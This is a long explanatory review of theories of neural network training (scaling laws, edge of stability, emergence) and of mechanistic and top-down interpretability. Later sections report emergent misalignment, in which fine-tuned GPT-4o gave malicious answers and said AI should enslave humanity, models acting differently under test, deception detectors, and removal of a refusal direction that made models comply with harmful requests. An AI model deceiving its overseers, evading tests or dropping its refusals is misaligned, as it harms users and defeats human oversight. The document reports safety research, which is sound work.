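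In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√D. A network can therefore detect real ones only up to the distance where n^(−b) = D^(−1/2), which is n = D^(1/2b). If the network makes good use of everything within that distance, the loss above the floor falls as

D^(−g/2b).

For a collection of short stories written by AI, Cagnetta and colleagues measured g = 0.325 and b = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Training on ten times as many stories should therefore lower the excess loss by about 35 percent. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. When the group trained networks on each collection, the loss fell at close to the predicted rate.

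These were small networks that could use only a few tens of tokens of context, and the group leaves open whether the result extends to commercial models. Measuring g also required trained networks, because the researchers could not count every possible sequence of words and instead estimated the uncertainty from the losses of their best models. Even so, they obtained the exponent without fitting it to the scaling curve, which earlier theories had not done for real text. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025), for example, derives a power law from the frequencies of words but does not determine the values of the exponents.

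Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents hardly depend on the text at all. They propose

L = E + a/D^(1/3) + b/width + c/depth,

where width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, depth is its number of layers, and a, b and c are constants to be fitted. The first term comes from the operation that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, which makes learning slow down as predictions become confident. The second arises because a network represents more concepts than it has numbers to keep them separate, so they interfere with one another. The third arises because many layers do similar work and average out one another's errors.

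At the best ratio of width to depth, the last two terms together fall as N^(−1/3). Training takes computing power C in proportion to N × D, and the best way to use more of it is to increase N and D by the same factor. The excess loss then falls as C^(−1/6), so halving the loss that remains in excess takes 64 times as much computing power. Data from the Chinchilla experiments and from a second family of networks fit this rate. Liu and Gore expect the exponents to be universal, like those of fluids and magnets near their critical temperatures, and the constants to vary with the training text and the network's design.

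The two theories make different predictions. With an exponent of 1/3, ten times as much text cuts that part of the loss by 54 percent instead of 35 percent. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories could be right, with the text setting the exponent early in training and the general mechanism setting it later. The agreement they find with past data is weak evidence, because they knew the measured exponents in advance and count both 0.28 and 0.37 as close to 1/3. Simon and colleagues conclude that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents of realistic networks.

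### The edge of stability

Researchers have made more progress on a rule about sharpness during training. Sharpness measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes in the direction where it changes fastest. A narrow valley in the loss is sharper than a wide one.

Suppose the loss depends on a single weight and equals ½Sx², where x is the weight's distance from its best value and S is the sharpness. The slope is Sx, so one step of gradient descent changes x to

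x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x.

The error shrinks only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, so S must be below 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.01, the boundary is 200. If the sharpness is 150, each step multiplies the error by −0.5, so the weight overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it. If the sharpness is 250, each step multiplies the error by −1.5, and after ten steps the error is about 58 times as large.

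In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network to classify small photographs, using every training image at every step. At each learning rate η they tried, the sharpness climbed to about 2/η and then stayed at or just above it. By the simple calculation, training should diverge at that point, but the loss kept falling, though unevenly.

The calculation fails because it treats the sharpness as constant. If the sharpness instead depends on a second weight, y, the loss is ½S(y)x². The slope in the direction of y is then ½x²S′(y), where S′ is the rate at which sharpness changes with y. Gradient descent therefore moves y toward lower sharpness, and moves it faster when x is large. Once S passes 2/η, x swings back and forth more and more widely, which speeds up the movement of y until S drops below 2/η and the swings shrink. Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee worked out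 this mechanism for more general losses in 2022.

It explains why the sharpness stops near 2/η, but not why it rises that far. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), researchers have proved the rise for two-layer linear networks, whose units only multiply and add. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the rise occurs only if the sharpness starts below the level where it would settle. The rise still has no quantitative explanation for realistic networks. The rule holds most closely when each training step uses all the data. Developers train large models on small random batches, and the sharpness then usually settles at a lower value.

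In 2025 Cohen and colleagues averaged out the swings and obtained an equation for the smoothed path of the weights. The path follows the downward slope of the loss plus a penalty on sharpness, and it closely matches real training for several methods that use all the data at each step. The penalty represents the average effect of the swings, much as a parameterization in a weather model represents the average effect of gusts. Cohen's group calculates the penalty from the loss and the training settings, without needing a measured constant as Prandtl's formula did.

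### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon, Cohen and twelve colleagues argued in April 2026 that results like these are the beginnings of a theory, which they call learning mechanics. The theory would start from the update rule and predict averages and other coarse quantities during training, and researchers would test these predictions in experiments.

Their five lines of evidence include simple measured rules, such as scaling laws, and simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly. A linear network, for example, learns the strongest relation between its inputs and outputs first, then the next strongest. Other networks become easier to analyze as their width approaches infinity, just as a gas is easier to describe when it has many molecules. The weights of such a network either hardly move during training or change enough to form new features, depending on how the designer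 scales the output.

Research on training settings already lets engineers find the best learning rate on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and, with the right scaling, use it for a wide one. Different networks also often end up alike. In one experiment, image generators with different designs produced nearly identical pictures when they started from the same random noise.

Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws with Boyle's law for gases, which scientists found before they could explain it. Robert Boyle published the law in 1662, and Daniel Bernoulli derived it from the motion of particles in 1738. The comparison makes it reasonable to expect an explanation of scaling laws, but Simon and colleagues' examples from physics are all laws that lasted. The Phillips curve also began as a simple formula that fitted decades of data, but the relationship later broke down.

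Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, derived a gas law for training itself. They studied networks whose output stays the same if someone multiplies all the weights by the same positive number. Random differences between batches of examples push the weights of such a network away from zero. Weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, pulls them back. The two effects balance when

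λ × r²/2 = ((d − 1)/2) × T,

where λ is the strength of the weight decay, r² is the sum of the squared weights, d is the number of weights, and T depends on the learning rate and the size of the random differences. This has the form of PV = NkT, with λ as the pressure and r²/2 as the volume. If T stays fixed, doubling the weight decay halves r². The derivation assumes that the random pushes are equally strong in every direction. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, note that in real training they generally are not, and that training then need not reach an equilibrium of this kind.

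Simon and colleagues also reply to several objections. One is that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding it. They answer that large networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that other sciences also took decades. Another is that the networks people can solve are far simpler than a language model. They reply that theories of separate parts already help engineers, for example with learning rates. These theories do help, but that doesn't show that together they will explain a language model.

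Some critics say that a model's behavior is what matters, and that a theory of weights is too detailed to capture it. Simon and colleagues partly agree. They expect learning mechanics to explain little about meaning, and would leave that to studies of behavior and to mechanistic interpretability, which looks for features and circuits in trained networks. Other critics want a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues answer that both theories are necessary, and the dispute over exponents supports them. They also consider that AI systems might work out the theory first, but think people and AI are more likely to do so together. They argue that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand.

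### Sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities do not follow the smooth scaling laws. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion weights got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

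Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the way researchers measure success can create the jump. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 gets 0.5⁵, or 3 percent, of the answers right. At 0.9 per token it gets 59 percent, and at 0.98 it gets 90 percent. The error rate per token falls steadily, by a factor of five at each step, from 0.5 to 0.1 to 0.02.

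The addition results also include no model between 13 and 175 billion weights, so the rise from 8 to 80 percent could have been gradual over that range. Still, a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so people who want to use a model for arithmetic have good reason to care about the share of fully correct answers, which is the measure that jumps.

Later studies found that the objection explains some of the jumps but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites sharp changes in continuous measures and in networks' internal activity during single training runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) measured the probability a model gives to the correct token, which has no threshold, and still found that abilities appeared abruptly. It linked the jumps to attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the network uses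 at each point. Altering a small set of the components that produce these patterns brought out abilities in models that had not yet developed them.

Individual abilities can appear abruptly while the total loss follows a smooth scaling law if a model learns many separate skills, as Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.5), and the model learns skills one at a time, the most common first. After n skills, the remaining loss is proportional to the total frequency of the skills not yet learned, which is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so learning four times as many skills halves the loss. When n is large, each new skill reduces the total loss too little for the jump to be visible.

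### Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell on emergence

Krakauer and colleagues would call a network's ability emergent only if the network succeeds at a task because it has formed a new coarse-grained description inside itself, one that predicts what it will do without reference to individual weights. This is close to requiring a closed description. A sudden jump in performance isn't enough, even if it is a surprise. A computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last loop, and then work perfectly, but that doesn't make its success emergent. Researchers have to look inside the network to find such a description, because test scores can't establish that it exists.

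One possible example is a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal activity represented the state of the board. Another study suggested that the network relied on many rules of thumb instead of a compact model of the game, and Krakauer and colleagues consider the case unsettled.

They also contrast two ways complex behavior can arise. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple and nearly identical parts produce it through their interactions. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage when squeezed, although nobody designed or trained its atoms to do so. In "knowledge-in" emergence, which includes brains, economies and language models, a system absorbs structure from complicated surroundings as evolution or learning adjusts its parts individually. The more directly a language model's ability comes from its training text, the weaker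 the case for calling that ability emergent.

The same contrast applies to scaling laws. Cagnetta and colleagues' exponent comes from the statistics of the text the network learns, whereas Liu and Gore's exponents come from general features of the network and its training. The experiments in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* give some support to both explanations. Small networks followed scaling laws even when they learned to predict random walks between 8,000 randomly linked points, data that contain no power laws. When two-layer networks learned from language and simplified versions of it, the exponent for the amount of data changed steadily with how unpredictable the text was, but the exponent for the number of weights stayed near 0.5. Liu and Gore's formula also gives 0.5 if the number of layers is fixed, because the number of weights then grows as the square of the width.

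## Explaining a trained network from its parts or from the top (2020–2026)

A scaling law predicts a language model's loss from its size, but it can't explain why the model completes one sentence with "Austin" and another with "Sacramento". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer such questions by finding a network's features and the circuits that connect them. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for something recognizable, such as a place or a tone. Chris Olah and colleagues set out this program in 2020, after tracing how an image-recognition network combined detectors for windows and wheels into a detector for cars.

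Other researchers think this approach starts at too low a level. They favor top-down interpretability, which starts with a network's overall behavior or large patterns of activity and examines smaller parts only as needed.

### Finding features

As a language model processes text, each layer holds a list of several thousand numbers for every token. Most of these numbers have no recognizable meaning on their own, like the 512 numbers in GraphCast. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list by giving each concept its own direction, which is a particular combination of the numbers.

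A list of two numbers can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart on a flat sheet. The reading for each concept is how far the activity extends along its direction. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative readings to zero gives the right answer. If the first two concepts are both present with strength 1, each reads ½ instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are present at once. A list of thousands of numbers has room for a vast number of directions that barely interfere with one another.

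Researchers don't know the directions in advance, so they look for them with a sparse autoencoder, as in the GraphCast study. From the activity x, the autoencoder calculates a strength fᵢ for each feature i and then rebuilds the activity from those strengths:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ), x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Training adjusts eᵢ, bᵢ and the directions dᵢ to minimize |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalizes an inaccurate copy of x, and the second penalizes the use of many features. Researchers then name each feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers set this feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

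The same network can yield different catalogs of features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses feature splitting, in which one feature in a small catalog becomes several narrower ones in a larger catalog, and researchers have no principled way to choose between the catalogs. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of a language model from different random starting weights and found that only about 30 percent of the features matched. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that the broader groups of directions may be more stable. Because a feature depends partly on the tool that found it, researchers have to test its effect in the original network.

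### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where they work. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what a network's units calculate. It had 30 million features. For each prompt, they also kept the model's own attention patterns and added an error term for whatever the features failed to reproduce. With these held fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is

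(strength of the first feature) × (weight from the first to the second).

The researchers could therefore draw a graph of influences from the prompt to the answer and remove the weak ones.

One prompt was an incomplete statement about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" strengthened others that made the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together led to "Austin". After grouping and labeling the features, the researchers tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

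The test is evidence that the model used an intermediate step, but the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined the two-step route with a shortcut. In another experiment, the model wrote a rhyming couplet, and features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made it write a different line that ended in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found words planned this way in about half of the poems they examined.

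They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, they describe only a small fraction of what the model does. The way they alter features also guarantees some of the effects the graph predicts in the earlier layers, so changes in the model's final answer are better evidence for the graph.

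### Words that a model has not written

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a simpler way to find intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions of activity that make a model more likely to produce a given word, either next or later in the text. At each layer they calculated

J = ⟨∂(activity in the final layer) / ∂(activity in this layer)⟩,

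where the angle brackets mean an average over many positions in 1,000 texts. The derivative measures how much a small change at one layer shifts the last one. Multiplying the current activity by J, and then applying the model's own output step, gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The average matters because a derivative from a single text also reflects whatever the model happens to be doing there.

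Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answers "8" when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. In its middle layers, "spider" gets a high score, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed to "6". They tried similar swaps on 50 two-step questions. The answer changed to match the new intermediate step in 70 percent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

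These word directions account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity at any layer. To test whether they matter more than the rest, the researchers used another method to identify the pattern for each intermediate step, then split it into a part along the word directions and a much larger remainder. Swapping only the first part changed the answer in 61 percent of trials. Swapping only the remainder changed it in 28 percent, or 6 percent when the researchers kept activity along the word directions from changing in response.

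Gurnee and colleagues compare the word directions to a global workspace, a proposed mechanism in the brain that makes a little information available to many specialized processes. Some of a language model's processing bypasses this workspace. In one experiment, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activity after it had read a Spanish passage. The model answered "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello" in the passage's language, but it wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The word directions therefore do not form a closed description of the model, because its next word can depend on activity that they leave out.

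The method also misses concepts that have no single-token name, and some of its highest-scoring words make no sense to the researchers. They cannot yet predict which tasks will depend on the word directions.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) assesses the paper's claims at Anthropic's invitation. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but note that the brain's workspace relies on feedback loops that the network largely lacks. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, notes that the method finds the quantities a model stores but shows little about how the model calculates them.

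Nanda and two students repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He says the core claims held up, but the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of mistakes or a weaker model. In two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step. He suspects the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. That part of the replication therefore gives little evidence that Qwen uses an intermediate step.

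### Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument

Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott argued against the whole bottom-up program in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Their premise was that neural networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts joined by weak, nonlinear connections, and have properties their parts lack.

Their second premise is that scientists study complex systems from the top. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behavior neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that interpretability researchers should also begin with large-scale patterns. As further evidence, they point out that models often keep most of their behavior after losing entire layers.

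The third premise is about length. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If an explanation that short could capture the model, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much smaller one. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could recognize pedestrians in images, the problem would have been solved long ago. A short explanation has to leave out rare cases, which may be the ones that matter for safety.

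Finally, they argue that the methods have a poor record. Some maps of the pixels that supposedly drove an image classifier's decision hardly changed when researchers replaced the weights in layers of the network with random numbers. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, but the components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind researchers said they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott want funders to assume that the mechanistic approach will fail and to spend less on it.

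### Replies

The comparison with weather supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Meteorologists ignore molecules, but they derived Buys Ballot's rule from the fluid equations, which describe small parcels of air. Features resemble those parcels in that they also coarse-grain a lower level, the network's weights and units. Williams and colleagues similarly reject the charge of reductionism, because biologists find mechanisms in cells, organs and whole animals, and no single level is the mechanistic one. But the fluid equations give a nearly closed description of large-scale weather, and nobody has shown that features do this for a language model. The error terms in Lindsey and colleagues' graphs represent what their features fail to reproduce.

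Researchers can also run a network on the same sentence a thousand times, changing one feature each time, whereas meteorologists can do such experiments only in simulations. The results can still mislead, because later parts of a network may compensate for a removed part. Hu and colleagues compare this with zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to that region. Neither experiment alone would show what the region does. Hendrycks and Hiscott's observation about missing layers is similarly ambiguous, since a model might keep working because the missing layer did little or because other layers took over.

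The argument about length applies only to a complete explanation. The ideal gas law, PV = NkT, fits on one line because it leaves out nearly everything the molecules do, so its brevity doesn't imply that a gas could do without most of them. An account of how a model names state capitals can likewise be short and correct without covering how the model writes poetry. This answers the objection for someone studying one behavior, but not for someone who needs to know that a model has no dangerous behavior. Lindsey and colleagues accept that if their method finds no problem in a model, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

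Computational irreducibility raises a more fundamental objection. A language model uses a fixed number of layers to produce each token, but that token then becomes part of the input for the next. Theorists have shown that, under idealized conditions, networks of this kind can carry out any computation if they can generate enough intermediate steps. No general shortcut can then predict what every such network will eventually produce, and running a network may be the only way to find out.

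Nobody has shown that the behavior people worry about is irreducible in this sense. Israeli and Goldenfeld's automata show that a system with unpredictable details can have a simple higher-level rule, so it may be possible to predict whether a model will threaten someone without predicting its words. Running a model tests only the prompts people try, and the model may behave differently when tested. In some of the safety tests Gurnee and colleagues examined, "fake" and "fictional" scored highly inside the model, and suppressing the directions for those words sometimes brought out malicious behavior that the ordinary test had missed. Nanda cautions that suppressing a word's direction also makes the model less likely to write the word, which could change what it writes next.

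### Working from the top

Hendrycks helped develop a top-down method called representation engineering, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. To study honesty, for example, a researcher runs a model on many prompts that call for honest answers and many that call for dishonest ones, and records the activity h at some layer. The difference between the averages is a direction:

v = ⟨h⟩(honest) − ⟨h⟩(dishonest).

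The researcher can then monitor the model by measuring how far new activity extends along v, or steer it by adding a multiple of v to h. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using such methods to make models more honest, more resistant to attack, and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects.

Other groups have found similar directions. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion weights. For each model, they computed a direction by subtracting its average internal activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Removing this direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In 2025 researchers at Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, trained a detector for deception in a model with 70 billion weights. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary conversations, it caught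 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers in their tests. They still considered it too unreliable to be a robust defense.

In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared methods for detecting concepts and steering behavior in two small Google models. Differences of averages were among the best ways to detect a concept and did better than sparse autoencoders. But asking for the desired behavior in the prompt steered the models better than any method that altered their activity. Top-down methods have produced useful detectors, but their advantage for control is less clear.

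Like older detectors, they can succeed without identifying a cause because, as Hu and colleagues stress, information can be present in a network without affecting what it does. The researcher must also choose the concept beforehand. Lindsey and colleagues say that forming the right hypothesis is often the hardest step, and they had not expected to find planned rhymes when they began to trace the couplet.

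### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have been able to compare the two approaches on one higher-level rule. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity. About 20 percent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

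*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The flaws alone were therefore not enough, and the model also had to learn to supply flawed code to someone who had not asked for it.

Later in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activity before and after training of this kind. Several "persona" features had become stronger. In ordinary text, the most important of these was most active in the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them. They also found that training one misaligned model on about 120 examples of good behavior was enough to bring its rate of misaligned answers back to zero.

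This explains why training on code could affect the model's advice on other subjects. The model had apparently learned to imitate a type of character from its original training text, and the new training strengthened that character instead of a habit limited to programming.

Anna Soligo and colleagues found much the same cause with a top-down method. Without a catalog of features, they took the average difference in activity between misaligned and ordinary answers. Removing the resulting direction sharply reduced misalignment, even in models trained on other harmful data. In his commentary, Nanda suspects that a single prominent direction makes emergent misalignment fairly easy to detect. The sparse autoencoder had the advantage that researchers could read the passages in which the feature was active and learn what kind of character it represented. Researchers have not derived the 20 percent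 figure with either method. They know which internal pattern to change, but they still have to train a model and question it to find out how often it will misbehave.

### When a network implements an algorithm

An explanation in terms of features or circuits is usually a claim that the network follows some procedure. In 2021, Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed a standard for such claims called causal abstraction. Under this standard, changing a quantity in the procedure must always have the same effect on the answer as changing the matching activity in the network.

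Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks it first calculates S = a + b and then S + c. She runs it on 1, 2, 3 and then on 4, 5, 6. Next she repeats the first run, but replaces the activity she believes represents S with the same activity from the second run. If she is right, S is now 4 + 5 = 9 and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. She repeats the test on many pairs of inputs and counts how often the network gives the predicted answer.

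Even if her procedure gets a perfect score, it may not be the only correct one. The network might also calculate b + c somewhere else and combine the two results, in which case a different procedure would pass too. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched a network that was trained on a simple logical operation and small enough to check every possibility. They found dozens of circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly and, on average, several hundred interpretations that fit each circuit. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, conclude that matching an algorithm to a network is necessary but not sufficient for showing that the network implements it.

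The problem is worse if researchers may match the procedure to the network in any way they like. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, almost any algorithm can then pass the test. The activity may still contain the original numbers a, b and c, so a complicated enough mapping can recover them, do the addition itself, and write back whatever activity leads to the required answer. In one experiment, they used language models with random weights that could not work out who received a drink in sentences about John and Mary. With flexible mappings, an algorithm for that task still got a perfect score as a description of the models.

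Nagel's account of reduction had a similar weakness when it allowed any bridge principle. Many researchers therefore allow only simple mappings, such as single directions. This rules out the trick with random weights, but researchers must then assume that networks store intermediate results in this simple form.

Sun and Toneva try to avoid the problem by testing whether two networks work the same way, without identifying what that way is. They make many variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether activity differs more between the two sets of variants than within each. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, their score averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of language models and 0.13 between them. This agreed with earlier studies that traced different circuits in the two families. If the method holds up, researchers could study a small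 model and apply the result to a large one, though the models tested had at most 2.9 billion weights.

Williams and colleagues are less troubled by rival explanations. They doubt that a network has one true division into parts, and would judge each division by how well it helps people predict and change what the network does. That is reasonable when the explanations give the same predictions for every case of interest. If their predictions differ for an untried prompt, researchers still have to find out which is right. Similarly, two economic models that produce the same past totals can give different predictions about a new policy.

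### Full accounts and useful partial ones

*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability as separate approaches to research. Pragmatic researchers choose a measurable task related to safety and use whatever method helps. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind publicly adopted this approach in late 2025. Nanda thinks Gurnee and colleagues' method, like sparse autoencoders, is useful but flawed. He expects it to suggest explanations when a model does something strange, but also to raise many false alarms, and he wants to try it on Google's Gemini models.

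Some researchers want a complete account of how a network works. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared this goal to an MRI scan for AI and hoped to reach it within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott replied that the comparison better suits their own approach, because an MRI scan measures blood flow across whole regions of the brain and cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron.

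In late 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the ambitious goal easier to reach by training small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the right kind of mark, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The researchers could follow some of these circuits from the input to the answer. But the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability, which is far too much for the method to be used on the largest models.
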